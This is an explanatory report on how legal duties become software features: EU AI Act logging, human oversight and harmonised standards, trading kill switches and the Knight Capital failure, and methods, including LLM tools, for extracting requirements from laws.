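# Regulatory requirements translated into software design: guardrails, audit logging and human oversight

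## How a legal duty becomes a software feature

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and automated decisions increasingly contain duties that a company can only meet in software. A company that sells a hiring tool or a chatbot may have to make it refuse to produce certain outputs, record what it does, and let a person supervise or stop it. Legislators write these duties in general terms because the same wording has to cover thousands of products. Engineers then have to turn that wording into working features that someone can test.

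A guardrail is a software check that blocks, changes or redirects an AI system's input, output or action when it breaks a rule. For example, a bank's chat assistant might mask every full card number before a reply reaches the screen. An audit log is a record of events that a system creates automatically and an organisation keeps so that others can later reconstruct what happened. A hiring tool's log might have one line per CV, with the time, software version, score and what the recruiter did next.

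Human oversight means the arrangements by which a person can understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system in use. For example, a recruiter has oversight of a ranking tool if she can see why it put a candidate last, move that candidate up, and turn the ranking off. Human review is narrower and means a person's check of one output or decision. If a company's reviewers see one case at a time and nobody can halt the system, the company has very little oversight, even if it does a lot of review.

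The European Union's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024, reproduced in the AGORA document archive) requires logging and human oversight. Its strictest design duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which it defines by how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples.

### From the statute to the evidence

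The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. According to the definition quoted in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, a provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If a software company sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the company is the provider and the chain that sorts applicants with it is the deployer. A chain that builds the tool for its own use is both provider and deployer. A draft European standard, excerpted in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives internal use of an in-house system as an example of putting it into service.

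Design duties fall mostly on the provider, who may never see the system in use. The provider can build a stop button, but only the deployer can make sure that someone is nearby who knows when to press it.

A statute goes through several translations, by different bodies, before it becomes a finished feature. The European Parliament and the Council adopt the law. The Commission then asks the European standardisation organisations for technical standards. According to the European Commission, JTC 21 drafts the standards. Two of those organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up this joint committee in June 2021, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. They review the finished text against the Act and, if it passes, publish a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, with an annex that maps the legal requirements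 to clauses of the standard. While a standard is missing, official guidance can fill some of the gap. For example, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a *Conformity assessment guideline*.

The provider then writes a requirement (a sentence precise enough for a product to fail it), designs a feature, tests it and files the results as evidence for an assessor or a supervisory authority. Two phrases from the Act go through these steps very differently. The 90% in the right-hand column is invented, and the law contains no comparable figure.

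| Step | Who does it | "At least six months" (log retention) | "Effectively overseen by natural persons" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard or guidance | CEN and CENELEC; authorities | Little to add | How to choose, build and test oversight measures |
| Requirement | Provider | No deletion before day 184 | Reviewers catch 90% of planted errors |
| Design | Provider | A retention setting in the log store | A screen with reasons, a way to change the output, a stop control |
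| Test | Provider | Automatic, every night | A trial with people |
| Evidence | Provider, for an assessor or authority | The setting and the test results | The trial's design and results, and the reasons for choosing 90% |

The draft standard on quality management for AI providers, listed by iTeh Standards, follows much the same order. Its clauses start with identifying regulatory requirements, then cover design, verification, validation and product documentation. Later clauses cover monitoring, serious incidents and changes to the system after the sale, when a feature that has already passed its test may need another after an update.

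### Numbers, results and processes

The requirement to keep logs for "at least six months" is almost precise enough to be a specification. An engineer has to convert six months into days, which gives between 181 and 184 depending on the time of year, so 184 is the safe choice. A nightly test can then create a log entry dated 183 days ago, run the deletion job and check that the entry is still there. But the Act also requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so six months is only a minimum. A mortgage lender, for example, can't use a test to decide whether it should keep its logs for longer.

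The phrase "effectively overseen" does not specify a measure, so the provider must first decide what would count as effective. It might plant wrong outputs among the cases a reviewer sees and count how often the reviewer overrides them with a different decision. Or it might time how long an operator takes to halt the system. Of these two tests, only the first can expose automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider must also set a threshold. Catching 90% of planted errors may be adequate for marking exams but far too low in an operating theatre. An authority that disagrees can challenge the measure, the threshold or the realism of the trial.

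*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published soon after the Act's adoption by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, concludes that it may not be possible to prescribe oversight measures for every system. It recommends that a standard instead set out how providers should select, implement and test these measures, with people taking part in the tests where necessary. It reaches the same conclusion about accuracy thresholds. The paper is a little more optimistic about standardising logs. It suggests that a standard could fix a minimum set of entries for all systems, such as timestamps, versions and user actions, and then require each provider to draw up a logging plan with criteria for which further events to record.

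Some legal duties set a number, such as the six months for which logs must be kept. Others set a result and leave the means open, as with effective oversight. A third kind requires a process. Article 17 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, a documented way of organising design, testing and correction. Number rules are easy to check, but a company can obey one without serving its purpose, since a log kept for six months may contain nothing useful. Result rules address the purpose directly, but the provider cannot be sure it has complied until an authority takes a view. Under a process rule, the provider always has documents to show, but they do not prove that the product behaves well.

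Legislators sometimes replace a duty to achieve a result with a duty to take measures. Article 4 of the Act originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed this to a duty to "take measures to support" that literacy, and added that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) concludes that companies should document their training programmes but need not certify anyone's competence. The new text also gives the Commission and member states a duty to support literacy. Cooley, another law firm, summarises the change as a shift towards that duty, which goes too far because companies still have a duty of their own. Summaries like this can easily alter a requirement before any engineer sees it.

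### Counting a guardrail's errors

For guardrails, the measure nearly always comes down to two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless item that a check wrongly flags or blocks. A false negative is a harmful item that a check wrongly lets through. Suppose a filter reads 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
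| Harmless messages | 297 (false positives) | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

The filter misses 10% of the harmful messages and blocks 3% of the harmless ones. Because harmless messages are much more common, 297 of the 387 messages it blocks, about three in four, are harmless. Anyone who reviews the blocked messages by hand will therefore spend most of their time releasing them.

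Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. This filter judges 96.9% of messages correctly, but one that blocked nothing would score 99%. A filter that blocks nothing would therefore satisfy a rule that requires "95% accuracy" without specifying which kind of error matters. Most filters score each item and block those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful messages but usually blocks more harmless ones too. Someone has to decide how many harmless messages it is acceptable to block to catch one more harmful one. If the law does not specify this, the provider will decide, perhaps without realising that it is making a legal judgement.

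### What a harmonised standard does in law

A provider who has chosen a measure and a threshold would like to know in advance that an authority will accept them, and a harmonised standard can offer some assurance. In EU law, this is a European standard that a standardisation organisation adopts at the Commission's request to support EU legislation. It gains legal force when its reference is published in the Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*), a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements. The European Commission explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system has to show that it falls short.

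The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so a cybersecurity standard creates no presumption about oversight. A provider can also ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but it then bears the burden of proof. The Joint Research Centre points out that a text containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption, and the recitals of the 2026 amendment also exclude the Act's codes of practice. Existing international standards often fit the Act badly. The European Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known standard for managing AI within an organisation, out of line with the quality management system in the Act, so it requested a new standard.

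Standards also affect who examines the evidence. Before sale or use, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that a system meets the legal requirements. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of stand-alone high-risk use. For seven of them, including hiring and credit, the European Commission's *Article 43* text prescribes internal control, meaning that the provider does the assessment itself. The exception is biometrics, which includes face recognition. According to the German technical association VDE, providers of biometric systems may use internal control if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute for those standards. Otherwise a notified body, an officially designated outside assessor, must examine the system. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification unless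 it planned and documented the change beforehand.

Self-assessment makes the provider's own test records unusually important. For a CV-sorting tool, no outsider has to look at the oversight trial before the product goes on sale, so a weak trial may go unnoticed until an authority asks for the file or something goes wrong.

### The timetable and the missing standards

The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, in ten areas including logging, human oversight and accuracy. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Joint Research Centre had earlier attributed the slow pace to difficulty reaching consensus on new work items and their scope.

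Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, when few of the benchmarks for compliance were finished. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those in hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Its recitals cite delays in standards, guidance and the establishment of national authorities. A new ban on AI generators of non-consensual intimate images has applied since 2 December 2026, and the recital on it lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards.

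The amendment also clarifies a grace period. A provider that lawfully placed one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying that model without new duties as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, the full set of requirements applies. Software that is constantly revised may therefore not stay exempt for long.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission published the reference in the Official Journal. In late October, European Parliament Research still listed all the other standards as under development.

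EN 18286 chiefly supports Article 17, a process rule, so a provider that follows the standard gains, at most, a presumption that it manages quality properly. That presumption doesn't cover whether its logs record the right events or whether a person can effectively oversee its product, so the provider must still choose and defend its own measures for both. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything", which seems much too strong for logs and oversight.

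The committees working on the remaining standards will make some of those choices, and outsiders have found their work hard to follow. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, pressed the Commission for more openness about how the standardisation organisations develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

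## Order limits and kill switches in algorithmic trading

Securities regulators began writing rules of this kind for trading programs in 2010, fourteen years before the AI Act. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least part of an order, such as its price, size or timing, often with no person involved before the order reaches the market. A faulty program can send thousands of wrong orders before anyone notices. Many of these programs follow fixed formulas without machine learning, but the rules for them require the same guardrails, audit logs and human oversight.

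### The duties in US and EU law

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar platform, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also be reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, meaning those that have a price or size out of range or look like duplicates.

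The firm must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule does not set a number for any limit or mention a kill switch.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, is much more detailed:

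| Control | What the firm must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Order checks | Apply price collars and maximum order values, order volumes and message numbers | 15 |
| Kill functionality | Be able to "cancel immediately" any or all unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues | 12 |
| Real-time monitoring | Generate alerts "within five seconds after the relevant event" | 16 |
| Order records | If it trades at high frequency, record each order immediately and keep the record for five years | 28 |
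| Stress test | Test yearly with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months | 10 |
| Self-assessment | Review its systems and its compliance yearly and write a validation report, which senior management approves | 9 |

These numbers cover speed, storage and testing. The regulation does not set a maximum order size or price deviation, so each firm sets its own limits.

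A kill switch is the trading industry's name for a stop function, a control that halts a system and leaves it in a safe state. Article 12 is narrower, covering only orders that the market has not yet executed. Cancelling them does not reverse completed trades or prevent the program from sending new orders a moment later. Other articles require the firm to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and to have arrangements for managing the positions it is left with. The kill switch must therefore perform at least two actions in sequence, first blocking new orders and then cancelling the open ones.

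Article 12 also requires the firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for every order it has sent. Without that information, the firm could not use the kill switch to cancel only a faulty program's orders. An annex prescribes the format of each field in high-frequency firms' order records, including timestamps with seconds given to six decimal places and a code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. The retention period is five years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months. A separate change record must show when someone altered the trading software, who did it, who approved it and what changed.

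### One order through the checks

Suppose a client asks to buy 20,000 shares in a company whose last price was €20.00. The firm's program splits this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders so that no single purchase moves the price much. After it has sent child orders for 18,000 shares, a bug makes it create another for 5,000 at €20.40. The limits in this example are invented.

| Check | Limit | With this order | Result |
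|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | €19.40 to €20.60 (3% either side) | €20.40 | Pass |
| Order volume | 10,000 shares | 5,000 shares | Pass |
| Order value | €150,000 | €102,000 | Pass |
| Messages | 100 per second | 41st this second | Pass |
| Firm's total exposure | €5 million | €4.6 million | Pass |
| Total for the parent order | 20,000 shares | 23,000 shares | Block |

When an order fails a check, the software rejects it, logs the time, the order's code and the check it failed, and alerts the staff who monitor trading. Article 15 allows a firm to send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management function must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it.

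If a trading program repeats an order by mistake, each order can look normal, and only the running total reveals the bug. Article 15 does not explicitly list a check on the parent order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market supervisors, made the check explicit in February 2026. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) tells firms to apply limits to both parent and child orders, and to check the cumulative total in case the program gets stuck in a loop.

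Article 15 requires firms to count every order towards their exposure limits as soon as they send it. If a firm counted orders only after the market executed them, a fast program could send hundreds before the total changed.

An engineer can easily test whether such a check works by sending one order at €20.60 and another at €20.61 in a test system, and confirming that only the first gets through. ESMA expects firms to run tests before they deploy a control, after any major change to it, and after any event suggesting that it may have failed. It is harder to judge whether 3% is the right collar, because that depends on how much the share normally moves. ESMA wants firms to justify their limits with quantitative data and to count how often each one triggers. The count needs careful interpretation, because a limit that never triggers may be too loose.

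### Where the check has to sit

All six checks are safer in a separate gateway than in the trading program itself. The gateway holds the firm's only connection to the exchange, so every order has to pass through it, whichever program created the order and whatever went wrong before it arrived. Checks inside the trading program could be skipped if that program failed, for example because an old version was still running on one machine.

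The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found this arrangement at many of the ten trading firms it examined for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), and listed it as good practice. EU law requires a similar separation when a firm lets clients trade through its connection. Under Article 20, the clients' orders must always pass through checks that the firm sets and controls, even if the clients have their own.

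Because people can also bypass a check, ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which EU firms must have, from soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold that a trader can dismiss, preferably only after re-entering the order's details. A hard block stops the order, and the trader must not be able to get around it by changing the limit or splitting the order. ESMA also suggests writing hard limits into the algorithm's code where possible. This stops traders from adjusting them but offers little protection if the algorithm itself is faulty, so the firm still needs the gateway.

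### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million after a fault in its order router, the program that split parent orders and sent the child orders to exchanges. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

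The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the completed trades and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone had started the function after that, it would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

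In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes/no setting on an order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. Staff began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers, where the flag still started Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a second person to do so.

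An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market open at 9:30. The emails named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, Power Peg received 212 customer orders and continuously sent child orders for them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router. The router stayed connected to the market while the technology team looked for the fault. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the flag then started Power Peg on those servers as well.

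Knight's router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. Other investors were also affected. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a maximum order size would probably have let nearly all of them through. The abnormal figure was the total, which came to roughly 19,000 trades for each customer order. The Market Access Rule already required controls against duplicate orders and against breaches of a firm-wide capital limit, and either could have cut the incident short. Knight had neither at the point where orders left the firm:

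| Control | State at Knight |
|---|---|
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Missing |
| Firm-wide capital limit that blocks orders | Missing |
| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | Missing |
| Other checks for erroneous orders | Misplaced: mostly in systems that handled orders before the router did |
| Price limit of 9.5% from the best market price | In place, but did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had |
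| $2 million position limit on the account where the trades collected | In place, but not connected to anything that could block an order |
| Warning emails | Unused |

Senior staff saw a large position building up in that account when the market opened. But their monitoring screen showed positions without the limits, so a viewer had to know each limit already. The screen raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, which made each trade's origin hard to trace.

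An alert within five seconds, as EU law now requires, would have helped Knight only a little. Its router averaged about 7,000 trades every five seconds, and the staff who noticed the problem at the opening still took 45 minutes to stop it. They needed an automatic block, or clear authority to disconnect the router before they understood the fault.

Knight had also reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Such a review cannot identify missing controls. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still counted it as a violation.

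Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data to generate live quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC noted that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the August 2012 disaster. But a double-check only guards against a missed server, while a block at the router would have limited the damage from any upstream fault.

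Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost in the market, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### What regulators changed afterwards

In the US, the Market Access Rule remained the main instrument, and regulators added duties around it. The *Market Access Rule* page of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists two FINRA additions: 2015 guidance on supervising algorithmic trading, and a 2016 rule requiring people who design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms to register.

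Several articles of the EU regulation closely match Knight's failures. A designated person must review every material change to the live trading environment. Before deploying an algorithm, the firm must cap the number of securities it can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it can reach. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have policies on their members' obligation to operate a kill switch.

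Recent inspections suggest that most firms now have software for pre-trade controls, but that there are weaknesses in how they set and oversee it. In 2024, following a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national authorities examined firms' pre-trade controls across the EU. Most firms had them, but ESMA found that their practices often differed and were "not always robust". The FCA judged the controls adequate at all ten firms it reviewed. At some, however, nobody had written down who was responsible for the controls, or compliance staff understood them poorly. Some yearly self-assessments omitted parts of the regulation. In the US, FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA found firms with unreasonable credit and capital limits.

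### Trading systems that use machine learning

ESMA acknowledges that neither the EU regulation nor the directive behind it specifically addresses AI. This hardly matters for the order limits, because a cap of 10,000 shares works the same way whether the order comes from a fixed formula, a neural network or a person. However, ESMA does ask firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits.

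Testing is more difficult. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must use testing methods that ensure it "does not behave in an unintended manner", and it must test again after a substantial change. Unlike a conventional program, a model that retrains on new data every night can start behaving differently without anyone editing the code. ESMA's briefing lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider a new test. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

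An engineer can turn that warning into a rule by comparing each new model with the version the firm last tested. Suppose a firm runs each night's model on the same set of past market data and retests it if more than 5% of its orders differ from those of the last tested version. If the firm compared it with the previous night's model instead, a model that shifted by 1% a night would never trigger a retest, even though after ten nights up to 10% of its orders could differ from those of the last tested version. These percentages are illustrative, and ESMA gives none.

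The regulation requires compliance staff to have at least "a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate. In its briefing, ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This inference is a stretch, because someone can understand in general how a neural network trades without being able to say why it sold a particular share. The briefing is not binding and proposes no test of explainability. ESMA also notes that AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the Act's requirement for a stop button does not apply to it.

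US regulators have so far relied on their existing rules. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says that these rules are technologically neutral and still apply when firms use generative AI. It suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people check the results. In May 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use.

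Some brokers now let retail customers connect AI agents from other companies to their accounts, with disclaimers that the broker does not supervise or audit the agent. In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the US House of Representatives asked the SEC whether it requires safeguards such as order-size limits, trade approvals and transaction logs for this kind of trading. The Market Access Rule already covers part of the problem, since a broker's limits must apply to customers who direct their own trades through its connection. But those limits exist to protect the broker and the market, so they will not stop an agent that misreads its owner's instructions and places a modest order for the wrong share at a normal price.

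## One company's implementation of fourteen EU AI Act duties

Trading firms have detailed rules and years of supervisors' comments on them, whereas companies preparing for the AI Act have mostly had the Act itself and very few finished standards. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed a small company as its staff turned fourteen of the Act's requirements into engineering tasks.

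### The company and the workshop

The company makes AI software that helps industrial workers learn and carry out their tasks. About ten people work in development and related roles. It already held certificates for information security and AI management, but these cover how an organisation runs, while the AI Act sets requirements for each product. None of its products counted as high-risk, so twelve of the fourteen requirements, which come from the Act's provisions on high-risk systems, did not yet bind the company. Management wanted to be ready in case later products were high-risk.

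Simon Jarvers was the study's first author and the company's AI governance officer. The researchers condensed Articles 9 to 15, 50 and 72 and Annex IV into fourteen requirements, drawing on Jarvers's earlier consultations with legal scholars. They left out duties that mainly concern management or outside assessors. The chief technology officer then helped adapt the list to the company's work.

In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on the list, the most time management would pay for. They split the requirements among three groups, each of which had about 20 minutes to write down what the company already did about them and another 20 to propose improvements. Everyone then placed the proposals on a chart of impact against effort. Afterwards the researchers refined the proposals, agreed a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer,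 and entered the tasks in the software the developers already used to manage their work.

Four of the fourteen requirements led to these tasks:

| Article | Requirement | First task | Planned next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Log events automatically | Set up Langfuse, a shared tracing tool | Use it for metrics and monitoring as well |
| 14 | Design for human oversight | Document the existing workflow with screenshots and diagrams | Design warnings about automation bias |
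| 50(1) | Tell people they are dealing with AI | Check where the product already does this | Make the notices consistent |
| 11 and Annex IV | Keep technical documentation | Draw diagrams of the system's architecture | Assign an owner and use the EU's simplified template once it exists |

The researchers tracked three of the first tasks over the following eight weeks. Installing Langfuse, which records the inputs, outputs and cost of each step an AI system takes, took two developers about 32 person-hours. They ran into a configuration problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed them only one more day because a customer deadline was close. Engineers can now trace what happened when a customer reports an error. But Article 12 requires certain high-risk systems to record who verified a result, and the company's logs identify only the customer organisation. Recording individuals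 would mean changing how users log in, and might conflict with data protection.

The check on AI notices took two hours. The chatbot's name, icon and opening message already made it clear that users were dealing with AI, so the company only had to document this. The architecture diagrams took eight hours and covered only part of what Annex IV requires. The European Commission had not published the simplified template for small companies twenty months after the Act became law.

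The study did not track the oversight task. The team considered this duty largely met because users review the AI's output and the product takes no action on its own. Screenshots can prove that a review screen exists, but not that users notice wrong output.

### How the developers saw the duties

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found three patterns in how developers relate to legal requirements. In some cases, the law required something they already wanted. Logging was the clearest example, since the team needed better tools for finding faults. In others, the product already did what the law required, as with the AI notices and much of the oversight design, but the developers hadn't thought of this as compliance.

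The third pattern was disconnection, where developers saw only extra work. Technical documentation, risk management and data governance all fell in the chart's high-effort, low-impact corner, labelled "Money Pit". Developers rated the architecture diagrams' value beyond compliance as "negligible". They were also unsure which data governance duties applied, because the company uses models that others have trained.

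The researchers' explanation is that developers care about duties that help users or themselves, and may do the minimum for duties that mainly help auditors. This seems plausible, but it also means developers' ratings are a poor guide to which duties matter. Developers at Knight Capital might also have seen a written procedure for checking installations as paperwork before the faulty installation that caused its losses on 1 August 2012.

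The study covered one company, with willing managers and two relevant certificates. Jarvers designed the workshop, helped to run it and studied the results, although an outside co-facilitator took independent notes. The surveys asked participants for their names, which may have made them kinder about a colleague's project. One participant wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. The researchers do not claim that the company achieved compliance, and they chose the three tasks they tracked to illustrate different relationships between law and development.

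### Extracting requirements from a legal sentence

The researchers chose the fourteen duties they judged relevant to developers. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do, has more systematic methods. *Analyzing Regulatory Rules for Privacy and Security Requirements* (Breaux and Antón, 2008) applied one to the US health privacy rule, which governs who may use and disclose patients' medical information.

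An analyst reads every statement in the law and classifies it as a definition, a right, an obligation or a constraint. A right is an action that someone may take, an obligation is one they must take or avoid, and a constraint is a condition that limits either. Each right or obligation must have exactly one subject, action and object. Words such as "if", "unless" and "except" indicate conditions and exceptions.

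When one rule overrides another, the analyst records which has priority. For example, a hospital that has agreed to restrict the use of a patient's records must honor that restriction, but it may share the records with another care provider if the patient needs emergency treatment. The software needs both rules and a record that the emergency rule takes priority. The analyst handles cross-references on a second reading, copying in the conditions from the other paragraphs.

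Article 50(1) of the AI Act can serve as an example of the method. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos summarise it as requiring that people "are informed of this interaction unless it is obvious from context". Their summary doesn't say who must inform them. The method requires a subject, so the analyst has to go back to the article, which places the duty on the provider.

| Part of the rule | Article 50(1) |
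|---|---|
| Subject | The provider |
| Type | Obligation |
| Action and object | Design the system to disclose that it is AI |
| Recipient | People who interact with it directly |
| Exception | This is obvious from the context |

An engineer could then write, "The chat window shows an AI notice before the user can send a first message." A test can open a new chat and check for the notice. The exception is harder because someone has to judge what is obvious and to whom, but a provider can avoid that question by always showing the notice. If the company in the study dropped its chatbot's opening message, it would have to rely on the name and icon, and so probably on the exception. An automatic test would catch that change, but the document from the two-hour check would be out of date.

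Breaux and Antón extracted 300 rules with 1,894 constraints from the 55 pages of the privacy rule. Two people working together spent about 26 hours on the rules and 29 hours on the priorities between rules, while still refining the method. The 58 exceptions produced more than 12,000 priorities between pairs of rules. Small words such as "and" were also ambiguous. One paragraph uses "and" to join eight types of information that an organisation may disclose. The software needs one kind of disclosure if this means all eight together, but there are 255 possible combinations if it allows any selection.

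*Legal Requirements Analysis* (2023) recommends that engineers work closely with legal experts when they model a law. It adds that capturing the law's full meaning requires an advanced form of logic in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, as happens when an exception applies.

### Linking duties to checks

A provider must also decide what evidence would show that it has met each requirement. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's duties into 11 high-level requirements, divides those into 48 smaller ones and attaches 66 verification activities. Each activity is either a control, which checks that a process, document or safeguard is in place, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. The paper also identifies whether each activity concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the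 final product.

For example, the map links the duty of human oversight to "human in the loop", and then to a control, which is to confirm that an operator can take over the system at any time. It links the duty of robustness to resistance to attacks, and then to a test in which people try to break the system.

Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. The seven activities for human oversight and the four for record-keeping are all controls, so a provider could complete every oversight activity without checking whether anyone catches a wrong output. The map also wrongly cites Article 18 for keeping automatic logs. The six-month minimum for logs is in Article 19, while Article 18 requires providers to keep documentation for ten years.

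Buscemi and colleagues applied the map to an AI system at Scania, the Swedish vehicle manufacturer, that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Some entries describe finished work, such as tests under heavy simulated traffic, while others are still instructions, such as to define how long to keep logs. The case shows that the map can organise the work, but not that the system complies. Buscemi and colleagues do not present the map as a definitive reading of the law.

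*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung et al., 2025) proposes a more specific method for oversight. The analyst compares what the system does with what each person around it does, looks for outcomes that nobody both understands and controls, and writes an oversight requirement for each one. In a user study, experts rated the resulting requirements higher than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. However, most participants were students, and nobody has yet validated the method on an industrial project.

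### Language models that read laws and questionnaires

Several research groups have tried to automate this work. *From Regulation to Requirements* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes Reg2Req, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to read a whole regulation. It selects the clauses that imply something software must do, then writes requirements and plain-language explanations for them. To test it, six requirements engineers labelled all 574 clauses of the AI Act by hand.

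The tool classified 80% of the clauses correctly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of selected clauses that were right with the share of right clauses that were selected, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. All 113 errors were false positives, clauses the tool selected but the engineers would have left out. The published scores imply that these made up nearly half of the roughly 250 clauses it selected. On the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the tool also missed six clauses. Missed clauses are more dangerous than false positives because they disappear from the output without warning.

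The engineers gave the 643 requirements that the tool generated for the AI Act an average of 4.45 out of 5 for completeness, but 3.54 for correctness. Exceptions and conditions caused many of the problems. One GDPR requirement was for the system to "respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4", which is not specific enough for a developer to implement. The tool processes each clause separately, so it has no equivalent of Breaux and Antón's second reading. The engineers had no legal training, so these scores measure agreement with other engineers and may not reflect what a court would decide.

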